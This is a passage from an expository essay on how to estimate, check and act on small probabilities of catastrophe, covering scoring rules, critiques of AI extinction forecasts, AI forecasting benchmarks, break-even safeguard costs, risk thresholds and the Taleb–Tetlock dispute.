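For the underwriter's payment system, the event tree gave a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the tree omits an important pathway, and that the yearly risk would be 1% if it does, her estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.11%. The expected loss rises from $10 million a year to $109 million. Refining the tree until its figure fell to one in a million would lower the total only to 0.10%, so she would do better to hire someone who had no part in building the tree to look for missing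 pathways.

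## Checking forecasts of events that may never happen

The underwriter now has an estimate of 0.11% a year for a collapse of the payment system, but no easy way to check its accuracy. A weather forecaster who often gives a 30% chance of rain can count how many of those days were wet. The underwriter will probably never see a $100 billion loss in her career, whether the true chance is 0.11%, a tenth of that or ten times as much.

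### What a score can detect

Tournament organisers grade probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, and lower is better for both scores.

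Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. A forecaster who says 0% has an expected score of 0.01, which is worse by only 0.0001. She could make up for more than a hundred such errors by forecasting 91% instead of 86% for one ordinary event that happens.

The logarithmic score punishes a forecast of zero without limit if the event occurs, because −ln 0 is infinite. That is a good reason never to write zero, but the rule barely separates one small probability from another. If the truth is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% does worse than one who says 1% by an average of

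0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 per question.

Luck easily hides a difference of that size. The table shows the total logarithmic scores of the two forecasters on 100 questions.

| Events that happen | Forecaster who says 1% | Forecaster who says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| One | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Two | 10.2 | 13.9 |

If the questions are independent and the true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 events happens, in which case the forecaster who was right gets the worse score. If the true probability is 0.1%, the chance of no event is 90%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the 1% figure a 29% chance after 100 questions without an event. If the true probability is 1%, the lack of an event becomes surprising only after about 300 questions, and the underwriter's question is answered once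 a year.

Questions about AI are rarely independent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts would count forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress as one large correlated failure instead of many separate ones.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

Some critics conclude that nobody should base policy on such numbers. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about estimates of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026). They don't object to the forecasts as research, but they think a government that restricts AI owes the public reasons a sceptic could accept, and that the forecasts don't provide them.

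A forecaster could look for those reasons in past cases. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for setting prices. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, suggests that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction is far more unusual than a Greek exit. They see animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

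Without past cases, a forecaster could still deduce a probability from a theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones occur. They also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable way to model AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it.

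That leaves the forecaster's own judgement as the basis for such probabilities, which have been described as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

They argue that a track record can't show who is right, because exaggerating small probabilities barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

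Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, so chance variation between the sets hides most of the difference between the forecasters. If both answer the same questions, much of that variation cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. Simply counting the events that happen can reveal severe exaggeration with even fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 500 independent events and none happens, her figures are very likely too high, because there would be only a 0.7% chance of that result if each true probability were 1%. This check can work when there are hundreds of questions, but extinction is a single question, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened.

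Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to be mostly overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and the infinite penalty for forecasting zero gives a forecaster who is unsure which of several figures is right a reason to report a high one. The penalty's effect is limited, though, because a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average of those figures, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%, which is also the figure an underwriter needs to calculate an expected loss.

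### From extinction to a $100 billion loss

The critique is weaker against forecasts of smaller disasters, though not all of them. The underwriter found four reference classes for losses above $1 billion, and their rates differed by a factor of 12. That spread is far wider than the car insurer's 20%, but she could still set a price with a wide margin. For losses above $100 billion, she had to extend the record with a tail curve, and her choice of curve changed the answer by a factor of about 1,600. The objection about past cases therefore regains most of its force for losses of that size.

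Whether a forecaster has a usable theory depends on the kind of disaster. Engineers can examine the parts of a payment system and measure how often its tests and backups fail. They can't do the same for an AI system far more capable than any that exists, or for a criminal who will change his plans when he meets a new safeguard. Causal estimates therefore work best for accidents in familiar infrastructure and worst for loss of control over a superintelligent system.

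The scoring objection applies fully to forecasts of a $100 billion loss, which the forecaster may never see, but it hardly applies to forecasts of incidents above $10 million, because her record shows four of them a year.

The demand for public justification doesn't apply to the insurer, because if she misjudges a risk, she mostly loses her own firm's money. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A government that banned a product because of the same 0.11% figure would have to justify that figure to the product's makers and users.

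### Replies to the critique

Hickman (2024), who was working at Metaculus at the time, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, using words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely", which different readers interpret very differently. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities such phrases meant, their answers varied widely.

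She also argues that changes in a forecast are informative even when its level is doubtful. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing predictions that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters made good sense of conflicting reports, but this is one successful case with a deadline about a year away, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for 2100.

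A reader of the original essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they can hardly know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because unreliable estimates are a poor basis for strict rules but don't show that the rules would do harm.

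Another reader pointed out that a forecaster can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, but AI risk has no such baseline, because companies make their products controllable as a normal part of making them useful. Anyone forecasting an AI disaster, including the underwriter, therefore has to specify which precautions they assume, as the MIT study did with its two scenarios.

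### Coherence across dates and sizes

A forecaster can check whether her probabilities are consistent with one another without waiting to see what happens. The probability of a disaster can't fall when the deadline moves later, rise when the damage threshold increases, or be higher for AI than for all causes combined.

She can also convert long-range forecasts into yearly ones and ask whether she believes the results. The LEAP experts' median probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

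| Period | Chance in the period, if none has happened before | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1.7% | 0.09% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 3.1% | 0.06% |

The yearly risk barely changes. These are a group's medians, so perhaps no single expert holds this view, but anyone who gave the same three numbers would be treating AI as about equally dangerous in 2028 and 2080. A forecaster who expects AI to become much more powerful, or much better controlled, should probably change at least one of those numbers. In AIRO's forecasts by language models, the yearly risk instead peaks at almost 0.3% between 2030 and 2050.

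Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that the theory of subjective probability requires a forecaster's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but not to match the world. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to every disaster at every date therefore passes every consistency check.

### Forecasts of nearer events

Smaller and earlier events provide some evidence for checking forecasts of severe ones. Harford notes that people can observe smaller losses of money or life, which might reveal something about larger risks.

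Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. Two years without such a loss favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.02. But suppose they also forecast whether any AI incident will cost more than $1 billion in those two years, and the first says 50% and the second 5%. The result favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1 if such an incident happens, and the second by 1.9 to 1 if none does.

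This helps only if a forecaster bases her answer to the larger question on the same beliefs as her answer to the smaller one. The link can be weak, as it was between near-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates in the 2022 tournament. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that better forecasts would save many lives in expectation even if the improvement were modest and reached only one to five years ahead. Such an improvement would be useful to the underwriter, whose policy runs for five years.

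### Agreement between methods

The underwriter can also compare her estimates of the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. Her panel's median was 0.1% and its mean was 2.08%. Her reference classes gave 7% for a loss above $1 billion, or 0.07% for one above $100 billion if losses a hundred times as large are a hundredth as common. Her weighted tail curves gave 0.14%, and her event tree gave 0.11% for the payment system alone.

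Most of these figures are close together, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reference-class estimate uses the tail curves for its last step. The event tree covers only one kind of disaster, so the total across all kinds should be higher than its 0.11%. Her panelists may also have read published base rates before answering. She would learn more if a different person applied each method without seeing the others' results.

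Disagreement is often more useful. Her steepest tail curve put the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from any cause at 0.0004%, lower than the event tree's estimate for the payment system alone. The chance of a loss from any cause can't be lower than the chance from one cause, so either that curve or the event tree must be wrong.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 claims and graded each method behind them on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are for policy and communication.

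| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a detailed scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |
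| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are informal judgements. Most of the underwriter's own methods fall in the second row, which includes base rates, tail curves and simple chains of events. This row has low grades partly because the modeller has so much freedom. Beard and colleagues describe an estimate of the risk of nuclear war whose author openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. The methods with the highest grades adapt existing models of the climate, influenza or asteroid orbits, and AI has no equivalent model. Every source in the review that discussed the threat from AI relied at least partly on opinion.

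They found no single best method, but recommended wider use of the Delphi technique and other structured ways of asking experts. They were less hopeful about weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions. That method works well elsewhere, but no test questions resemble an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Reciprocal scoring

Another way to grade a forecast without an outcome is to compare it with other people's forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the answer that another group of skilled forecasters will give, and scores well by coming close. If she expects them to try hard to be accurate, her best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer herself.

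In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that did have answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this result carries over to extinction. The method assumes that forecasters who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. If there is little evidence to find, extra work may not help. Forecasters can also now start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament, so their forecasts may converge without becoming more accurate.

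Reciprocal scoring can also reinforce the narrow rule. Suppose a security researcher has found a flaw in the software of most banks and puts the chance of a disaster at 2%. If she expects the other group, which doesn't know about the flaw, to answer 0.1%, she will score best by answering 0.1% too. An organiser can recover some of what she knows by asking for her own estimate as well, and by following up when her two answers differ widely.

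### A record of what would change the number

Hickman recommends that forecasters also write down in advance how they would respond to particular events. This makes it harder to explain away a surprise afterwards and provides another check on the present estimate.

Suppose the underwriter puts the chance of a $100 billion loss in 2030 at 0.2%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI incident will cost more than $1 billion by the end of 2028, and would then raise her estimate to 1%. The average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one, has to equal her present estimate. If *x* is her estimate when no such incident happens, then

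0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × *x* = 0.2%,

so *x* is 0.11%. If she wouldn't lower her estimate to 0.11% after two quiet years, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

One of Hickman's examples fails this test. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in 1,000. But 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, which is ten times the starting estimate. Given the starting estimate and the 1% chance of an attack, the estimate after an attack could be one in 10,000 at most.

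The same mistake is probably common among forecasters who follow the narrow rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster almost no chance but says she would take it seriously after a bad enough warning. She would have to multiply the chance of that warning by the chance she would then give the disaster, and the result may be much higher than her original forecast.

### What parity on ForecastBench means

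Language models could carry out many of these checks quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they had probably matched superforecasters. The top system on ForecastBench at the time, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute found no significant difference between the system's accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). That result does not prove that the two are equally accurate, and the institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time.

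Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to that old baseline in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. It also noted that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench entries with those prices. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction sites, and forecasters see the site's current probability, or price, before they answer. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have done by copying the price. After a correction for multiple tests, none did significantly better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's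 own basic models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable market price to start from, because few traders will tie up their money for decades and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

ForecastBench also contains little evidence about very small probabilities. About half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved. That is far too few to tell whether a forecaster should have said 0.1% or 1%.

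Other contests support the claim that AI and human forecasters do about as well as each other on ordinary short-term questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

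It is less clear how well AI systems handle the questions a catastrophe forecaster needs to ask. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the institute ran about a year earlier. Like human forecasters, they have also tended to underestimate AI progress. The institute's experts say that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the model then raises all its AI forecasts without working out the consequences.

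The institute plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 and to add quantile questions. For example, forecasters might estimate the level of losses that next year's total has a 5% chance of exceeding. They would get feedback within a year on the upper tail of ordinary quantities, but not on an unprecedented disaster.

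## Deciding on a small probability

A forecaster estimates the probability of a disaster, but the people who would pay for a safeguard or suffer the harm should decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. The decision also depends on what the safeguard costs, how well it works and how much harm people are willing to risk. If the forecaster inflates her estimate to be safe and the decision-maker then adds his own margin, they count the same caution twice. If she rounds a small probability down to zero, she has in effect decided that no safeguard is worth buying, however cheap.

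### The break-even probability

Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss. If the yearly chance is *p*, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of ½ × *p* × $100 billion, so it pays for itself when

*p* > $50 million ÷ (½ × $100 billion) = 0.1%.

The three tail curves that fit the underwriter's record gave yearly chances on both sides of that line.

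| Yearly chance | Expected loss prevented | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63% | $315 million | $265 million gained |
| 0.04% | $20 million | $30 million lost |
| 0.0004% | $200,000 | $49.8 million lost |

With the underwriter's weights for the three curves (20%, 36% and 44%), the combined chance is 0.14%. At that chance, the $50 million safeguard prevents an expected loss of $70 million, so a regulator who has to decide today and cares only about the average should require it. Under the same weights, there is still an 80% chance that the safeguard isn't worth its cost.

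He might therefore pay for better information first. If he could find out which curve was right, he would require the safeguard only if that curve gave a probability of 0.63%, for an expected gain of 20% × $265 million = $53 million a year. Without that knowledge, he expects to gain $20 million a year. Finding out is therefore worth up to about $33 million a year, and a study that only narrows the range is worth less.

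Waiting for more incidents is a slow way to learn. If the next five years brought another 20 incidents and none cost more than $1 billion, the combined estimate would fall from 0.14% to about 0.08%, just under the threshold, but the regulator would have gone without the safeguard for those five years. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), which was written about COVID-19, criticises this kind of waiting as the "delay fallacy". It argues that more observations from the middle of a distribution reveal little about its extremes, and that evidence about the extremes often arrives too late for anyone to act. This objection has less force against a quick investigation, since an engineer could find out in a few weeks whether the banks' backups run on the same software as the main system.

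### Measures that also help in ordinary years

The regulator can also look for a safeguard whose value depends less on the disputed probability. Ordinary incidents in the underwriter's record cost $200 million a year. If the safeguard also cut those losses by 15%, it would save $30 million a year, and its effect on catastrophic risk would have to justify only the remaining $20 million of its annual cost. The break-even chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.04%, which is the middle estimate. If the safeguard cut ordinary losses by 25%, it would pay for itself even if the catastrophe were impossible.

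Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research edited by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, recommends robust plans of this kind where forecasts are weak. Optimising for a forecast makes sense for something stable, such as energy demand in a settled region. For improbable, high-impact events, a planner may do better with measures that work tolerably well in many futures. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents Cooke summarises, advised adding buffers and delays between the parts of a complex system so that one failure doesn't immediately set off another. For example, a one-hour delay on large bank transfers would limit the damage from a software fault, a fraud or an attack that nobody has imagined. But extra safety features also make a system more complex and sometimes encourage managers to take more risks.

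### Limits on tolerable risk

Many industries fix in advance how much risk they will tolerate, instead of working out a break-even point for each decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. American regulators require aircraft to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent them from continuing to fly and land safely. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

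If the regulator applied the British limits to a $100 billion loss, two of the three estimates would be unacceptable, and the lowest, 4 in a million, would fall in the middle band. At that lowest estimate, the safeguard would cost 250 times the expected loss it prevents, so he probably wouldn't insist on it. At 0.63%, the safeguard would be compulsory but insufficient, because halving the risk would still leave it far over the limit. The British limits concern deaths, so he would need to justify applying them to money.

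A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable after all. It also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and her co-authors think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to base decisions on a risk limit alone. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra precautions, and use risk limits to help choose those thresholds.

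Most AI companies have set capability thresholds but not risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers usually judge acceptable risk by what a model can do rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm. Many also consider only the risk a model adds to a baseline, and their baselines differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 8% for defining risk tolerance because it had no explicit definition. Capability thresholds can be too strict as well as too lax. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was.

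### Risk aversion and irreversible harm

The break-even line of 0.1% assumes that losing $100 billion is exactly 1,000 times as bad as losing $100 million. For a company that the larger loss would bankrupt, it is much worse than that. A common way to model this is to value wealth by its logarithm, so that every halving of wealth hurts equally. With wealth *W*, a possible loss *L* and a safeguard that costs *C* and halves the risk, the break-even chance is roughly

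(*C*/*W*) ÷ (½ × ln(*W*/(*W* − *L*))).

| Wealth before the loss | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| $10 trillion | just under 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.095% |
| $125 billion | 0.05% |
| $101 billion | 0.02% |

A government that can spread the loss over a rich country has little reason to change the probability threshold for buying the safeguard. A bank with $101 billion should buy it even at the middle estimate of 0.04%. At the highest and lowest estimates, the decision is the same for every level of wealth in the table.

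Irreversible harm also lowers the break-even chance, because it makes the loss larger than it first appears. Suppose the disaster also left the country without a trusted payment system, at a cost of $20 billion a year for 20 years. The total loss would rise to $500 billion, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.02%. The regulator has a further reason to act early if it can relax a rule later but can't undo the disaster. But some rules are hard to reverse too, such as a ban that drives an industry out of the country.

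### Taleb's charge against forecasting tournaments

All of these decisions need a probability, and Nassim Taleb, who studies extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, who studies superforecasting, disagree about whether forecasting tournaments help to supply it. They began as collaborators. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished yes/no predictions from real exposures, in which the harm depends on how large the event is. They warned that people who use bets on yes/no predictions to protect themselves against real exposures can face disaster.

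By 2020 Taleb was calling superforecasting a "masquerade". In their paper on COVID-19, Taleb and colleagues argued that a forecasting tournament can at most estimate exceedance probabilities, the chances that a loss will pass a given threshold, and that these are "essentially useless for risk management purposes". An insurer needs to know how much she will lose when a loss passes the threshold. If the loss distribution has a heavy enough tail, the average loss may not exist, however well she knows the probability. Taleb and colleagues wanted forecasters to use extreme value theory instead.

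Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the argument into a formula. For a threshold *K*, the expected loss from events above it is

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*,

where the integral runs from *K* upwards. The first term is the chance of passing the threshold times the loss at the threshold. The regulator's calculation stopped there, because it counted every loss above $100 billion as exactly $100 billion. The second term adds everything beyond. The table includes it for the underwriter's three curves, with no loss allowed to exceed $10 trillion.

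| α | Yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion | Average size of such a loss | Expected loss the safeguard prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63% | $1.1 trillion | about $3.5 billion |
| 1 | 0.04% | $560 billion | $112 million |
| 1.5 | 0.0004% | $280 billion | $560,000 |

The middle estimate now supports buying the safeguard, though its probability hasn't changed. Taleb is right on this point, and multiplying a panel's probability by the threshold will understate the expected loss.

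Tournaments could still be relevant to tails. The second term consists of exceedance probabilities at higher thresholds, which a panel could in principle estimate by answering a question about each of a series of thresholds. Taleb and his co-authors would reply that small errors in these probabilities become enormous errors in dollar losses. With α at 0.7, a forecaster who gets a probability wrong by a factor of ten gets the corresponding loss wrong by a factor of about 27. But a fitted tail is no more reliable when the data are thin, as the underwriter's three curves show.

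### Accuracy and alarm thresholds

In 2022, between those two papers, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting had never aimed to measure tails. American intelligence agencies had paid for tournaments to improve analysts' judgements on questions that would soon be answered. The organisers chose questions whose outcomes experts considered 10% to 90% likely, such as whether Syria's government would fall in 2013. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals and control groups. Tetlock and his colleagues argued that dismissing this improvement is like dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

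Tetlock and colleagues mainly argue that accuracy and alarm thresholds are separate. A forecaster's accuracy determines how well she distinguishes real threats from false ones, while the decision-maker chooses how much evidence should set off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real threats but produces more false alarms. With more accurate forecasters, the decision-maker can catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms, but must still choose the threshold. The paper illustrates this with hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results. The table adds what an alarm would mean if one in 1,000 of the possible threats under review were real.

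| Real threats caught | False alarms on the rest, superforecasters | Alarms that are real | False alarms on the rest, regular forecasters | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 1 in 320 | 31% | 1 in 620 |
| 84% | 50% | 1 in 600 | 67% | 1 in 800 |
| 99% | 90% | 1 in 910 | 96% | 1 in 970 |

To catch 84% of real threats, even the superforecasters raise false alarms on half of the harmless cases. If 1,000 out of a million possible threats are real, they raise 840 correct alarms and 499,500 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 600 is correct.

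Alarms can be worth acting on even if only one in 600 is real. If each response costs $50 million, answering 600 alarms costs $30 billion. If responding to the real one halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, it saves $50 billion on average. At $200 million a response, answering the same alarms would cost $120 billion, more than it saves, so the decision-maker should raise the threshold or ignore them.

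These figures overstate how well forecasters would do on rare events, because the curves come from questions with much higher base rates. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer. They add that nobody knows how quickly it would fall, because no one had tested the methods on tail risks, and that statisticians may find better measures of skill for rare events.

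In their 2023 paper, Taleb and colleagues rejected the framework altogether. They said the language of false positives is useful in medicine but not in insurance, and they denied Tetlock's claim that the 2013 paper described the two approaches as complementary. They also asked what practical difference it would make to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent president would have done if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised his estimate of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. The answer to both questions is that a change in a forecast matters when it crosses the threshold for some available action. A rise from 1% to 10% will cross many more such thresholds than one from 15% to 17%.

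Each side also demanded the other's track record. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about the returns from his strategies for insuring against market crashes. Taleb and colleagues answered that a single record proves nothing about a mathematical claim, and asked why the superforecasters weren't rich. Neither Taleb's returns nor the superforecasters' wealth has much to do with whether anyone can estimate the chance of a $100 billion loss.

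### The precautionary principle

Some people would rather decide without a probability. The precautionary principle, in its strong form, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action, who must show that it is almost certainly safe before going ahead. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement, has a milder version, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Unlike the strong form, this version leaves room for a calculation like the regulator's, because the measures must be cost-effective.

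Tetlock and colleagues raise the standard objection to the strong principle, which is that it gives a veto to any vocal group with a worst-case story, whether about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. In a May 2020 post, Tetlock suggested that both sides in such a dispute make short-term forecasts on the main issues and stake their credibility on the results. Armstrong and colleagues, who proposed the Golden Rule, also reject the strong principle.

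Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, try to answer the objection by limiting the principle to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. A pedestrian who misjudges a road doesn't cause everyone else to die, and a monster in Loch Ness could harm only people near the loch, so neither calls for the principle. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread. By this test, the principle would cover an AI system that could permanently disempower humanity, but would leave a $100 billion loss to ordinary risk management.

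One argument for treating ruin differently from other losses is that small risks accumulate. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. This depends on the risk staying the same. If each exposure were half as risky as the one before, the total risk could never exceed 1 in 5,000.

They argue that greater uncertainty about a model makes extreme outcomes more likely, so a sceptic should be more careful. The narrow rule treats uncertainty in the opposite way.

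The narrower principle rules out many frivolous claims, but applying it still requires probabilities. Someone can always invent a story about a systemic and irreversible harm, and Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable it must be before even Taleb would dismiss it. The 2014 paper recommends treating "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable", but deciding which risks are genuine requires judging how probable they are. For natural events, the paper relies on the Earth's survival through billions of years of variation, but there is no such record for advanced AI.

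### Tiny probabilities with enormous stakes

Deciding by expected loss can produce strange results when the stakes have no limit. Suppose a stranger demands $100 and threatens to cause 10²⁰ deaths, perhaps across a future galactic civilisation, if he doesn't get it. Someone who gives his threat a one-in-a-trillion chance faces 100 million expected deaths, so by this rule she ought to pay. If she assigns a lower probability, he can threaten more deaths to offset it. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and it is an extreme case of the objection about invented catastrophes.

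One proposal is to accept the result. Its defenders point out that the alternatives lead to inconsistent choices or depend on arbitrary limits, but few people could follow this proposal in practice.

A decision-maker can also ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a billion. This matches how people behave, but the decision then depends on how the decision-maker divides up the risks. A thousand separate paths to disaster, each with a chance of one in 10 billion, would all fall below the cutoff, even though their combined chance is one in 10 million. Applying the cutoff to the total chance of disaster reduces this problem.

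Capping how much any outcome can count avoids the need for a cutoff. If no harm counts for more than 100 billion deaths, the stranger's threat counts as a tenth of an expected death. The drawback is that a catastrophe twice the size of the cap counts the same as one that just reaches it.

Alternatively, the forecaster can require a claim's starting probability to fall faster than its stakes rise, so that a threat to 10²⁰ people starts well below one in 10²⁰. This is sensible for threats from strangers, who can easily exaggerate the stakes, but it is a poor general rule because some real harms don't become rare that quickly as they get larger. Taleb and colleagues cite estimates of the tail exponent α below 1 for deaths in pandemics and wars, which means that death tolls ten times as large are more than a tenth as common.

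The 2014 paper on precaution takes the most extreme position, that ruin is infinitely harmful and so outweighs any finite benefit. But if every choice carries some chance of ruin, they all have infinite expected harm, and the rule can't rank them. The paper avoids this by treating some risks as practically zero, which amounts to a probability cutoff.

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe don't depend on this puzzle. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, which was one of the lowest figures in the tournament. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, not counting future people. Ignoring probabilities below one in a billion, or capping the number of deaths counted at 100 billion, would not change that result.

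## Whether the rules should be changed

In 2015 the *Journal of Business Research* published the article that proposed the Golden Rule, along with four commentaries and a reply from the article's authors. The commentators broadly accepted that the rule improves typical forecasts, but they disagreed with the authors about rare events, estimates of uncertainty, and whether any such rule can be general.

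### Objections to the Golden Rule

In *The golden rule of forecasting*, Soyer and Hogarth (2015) question the rule's scope and stress the importance of highly improbable events. They describe the rule as an approach that "mainly involves extrapolating from the present". Only ten of the 28 guidelines concern extrapolation, so their description fits the narrow rule better than the broad rule that Armstrong and colleagues proposed. Busy forecasters will probably also read the rule this way, given that two forecasting researchers did.

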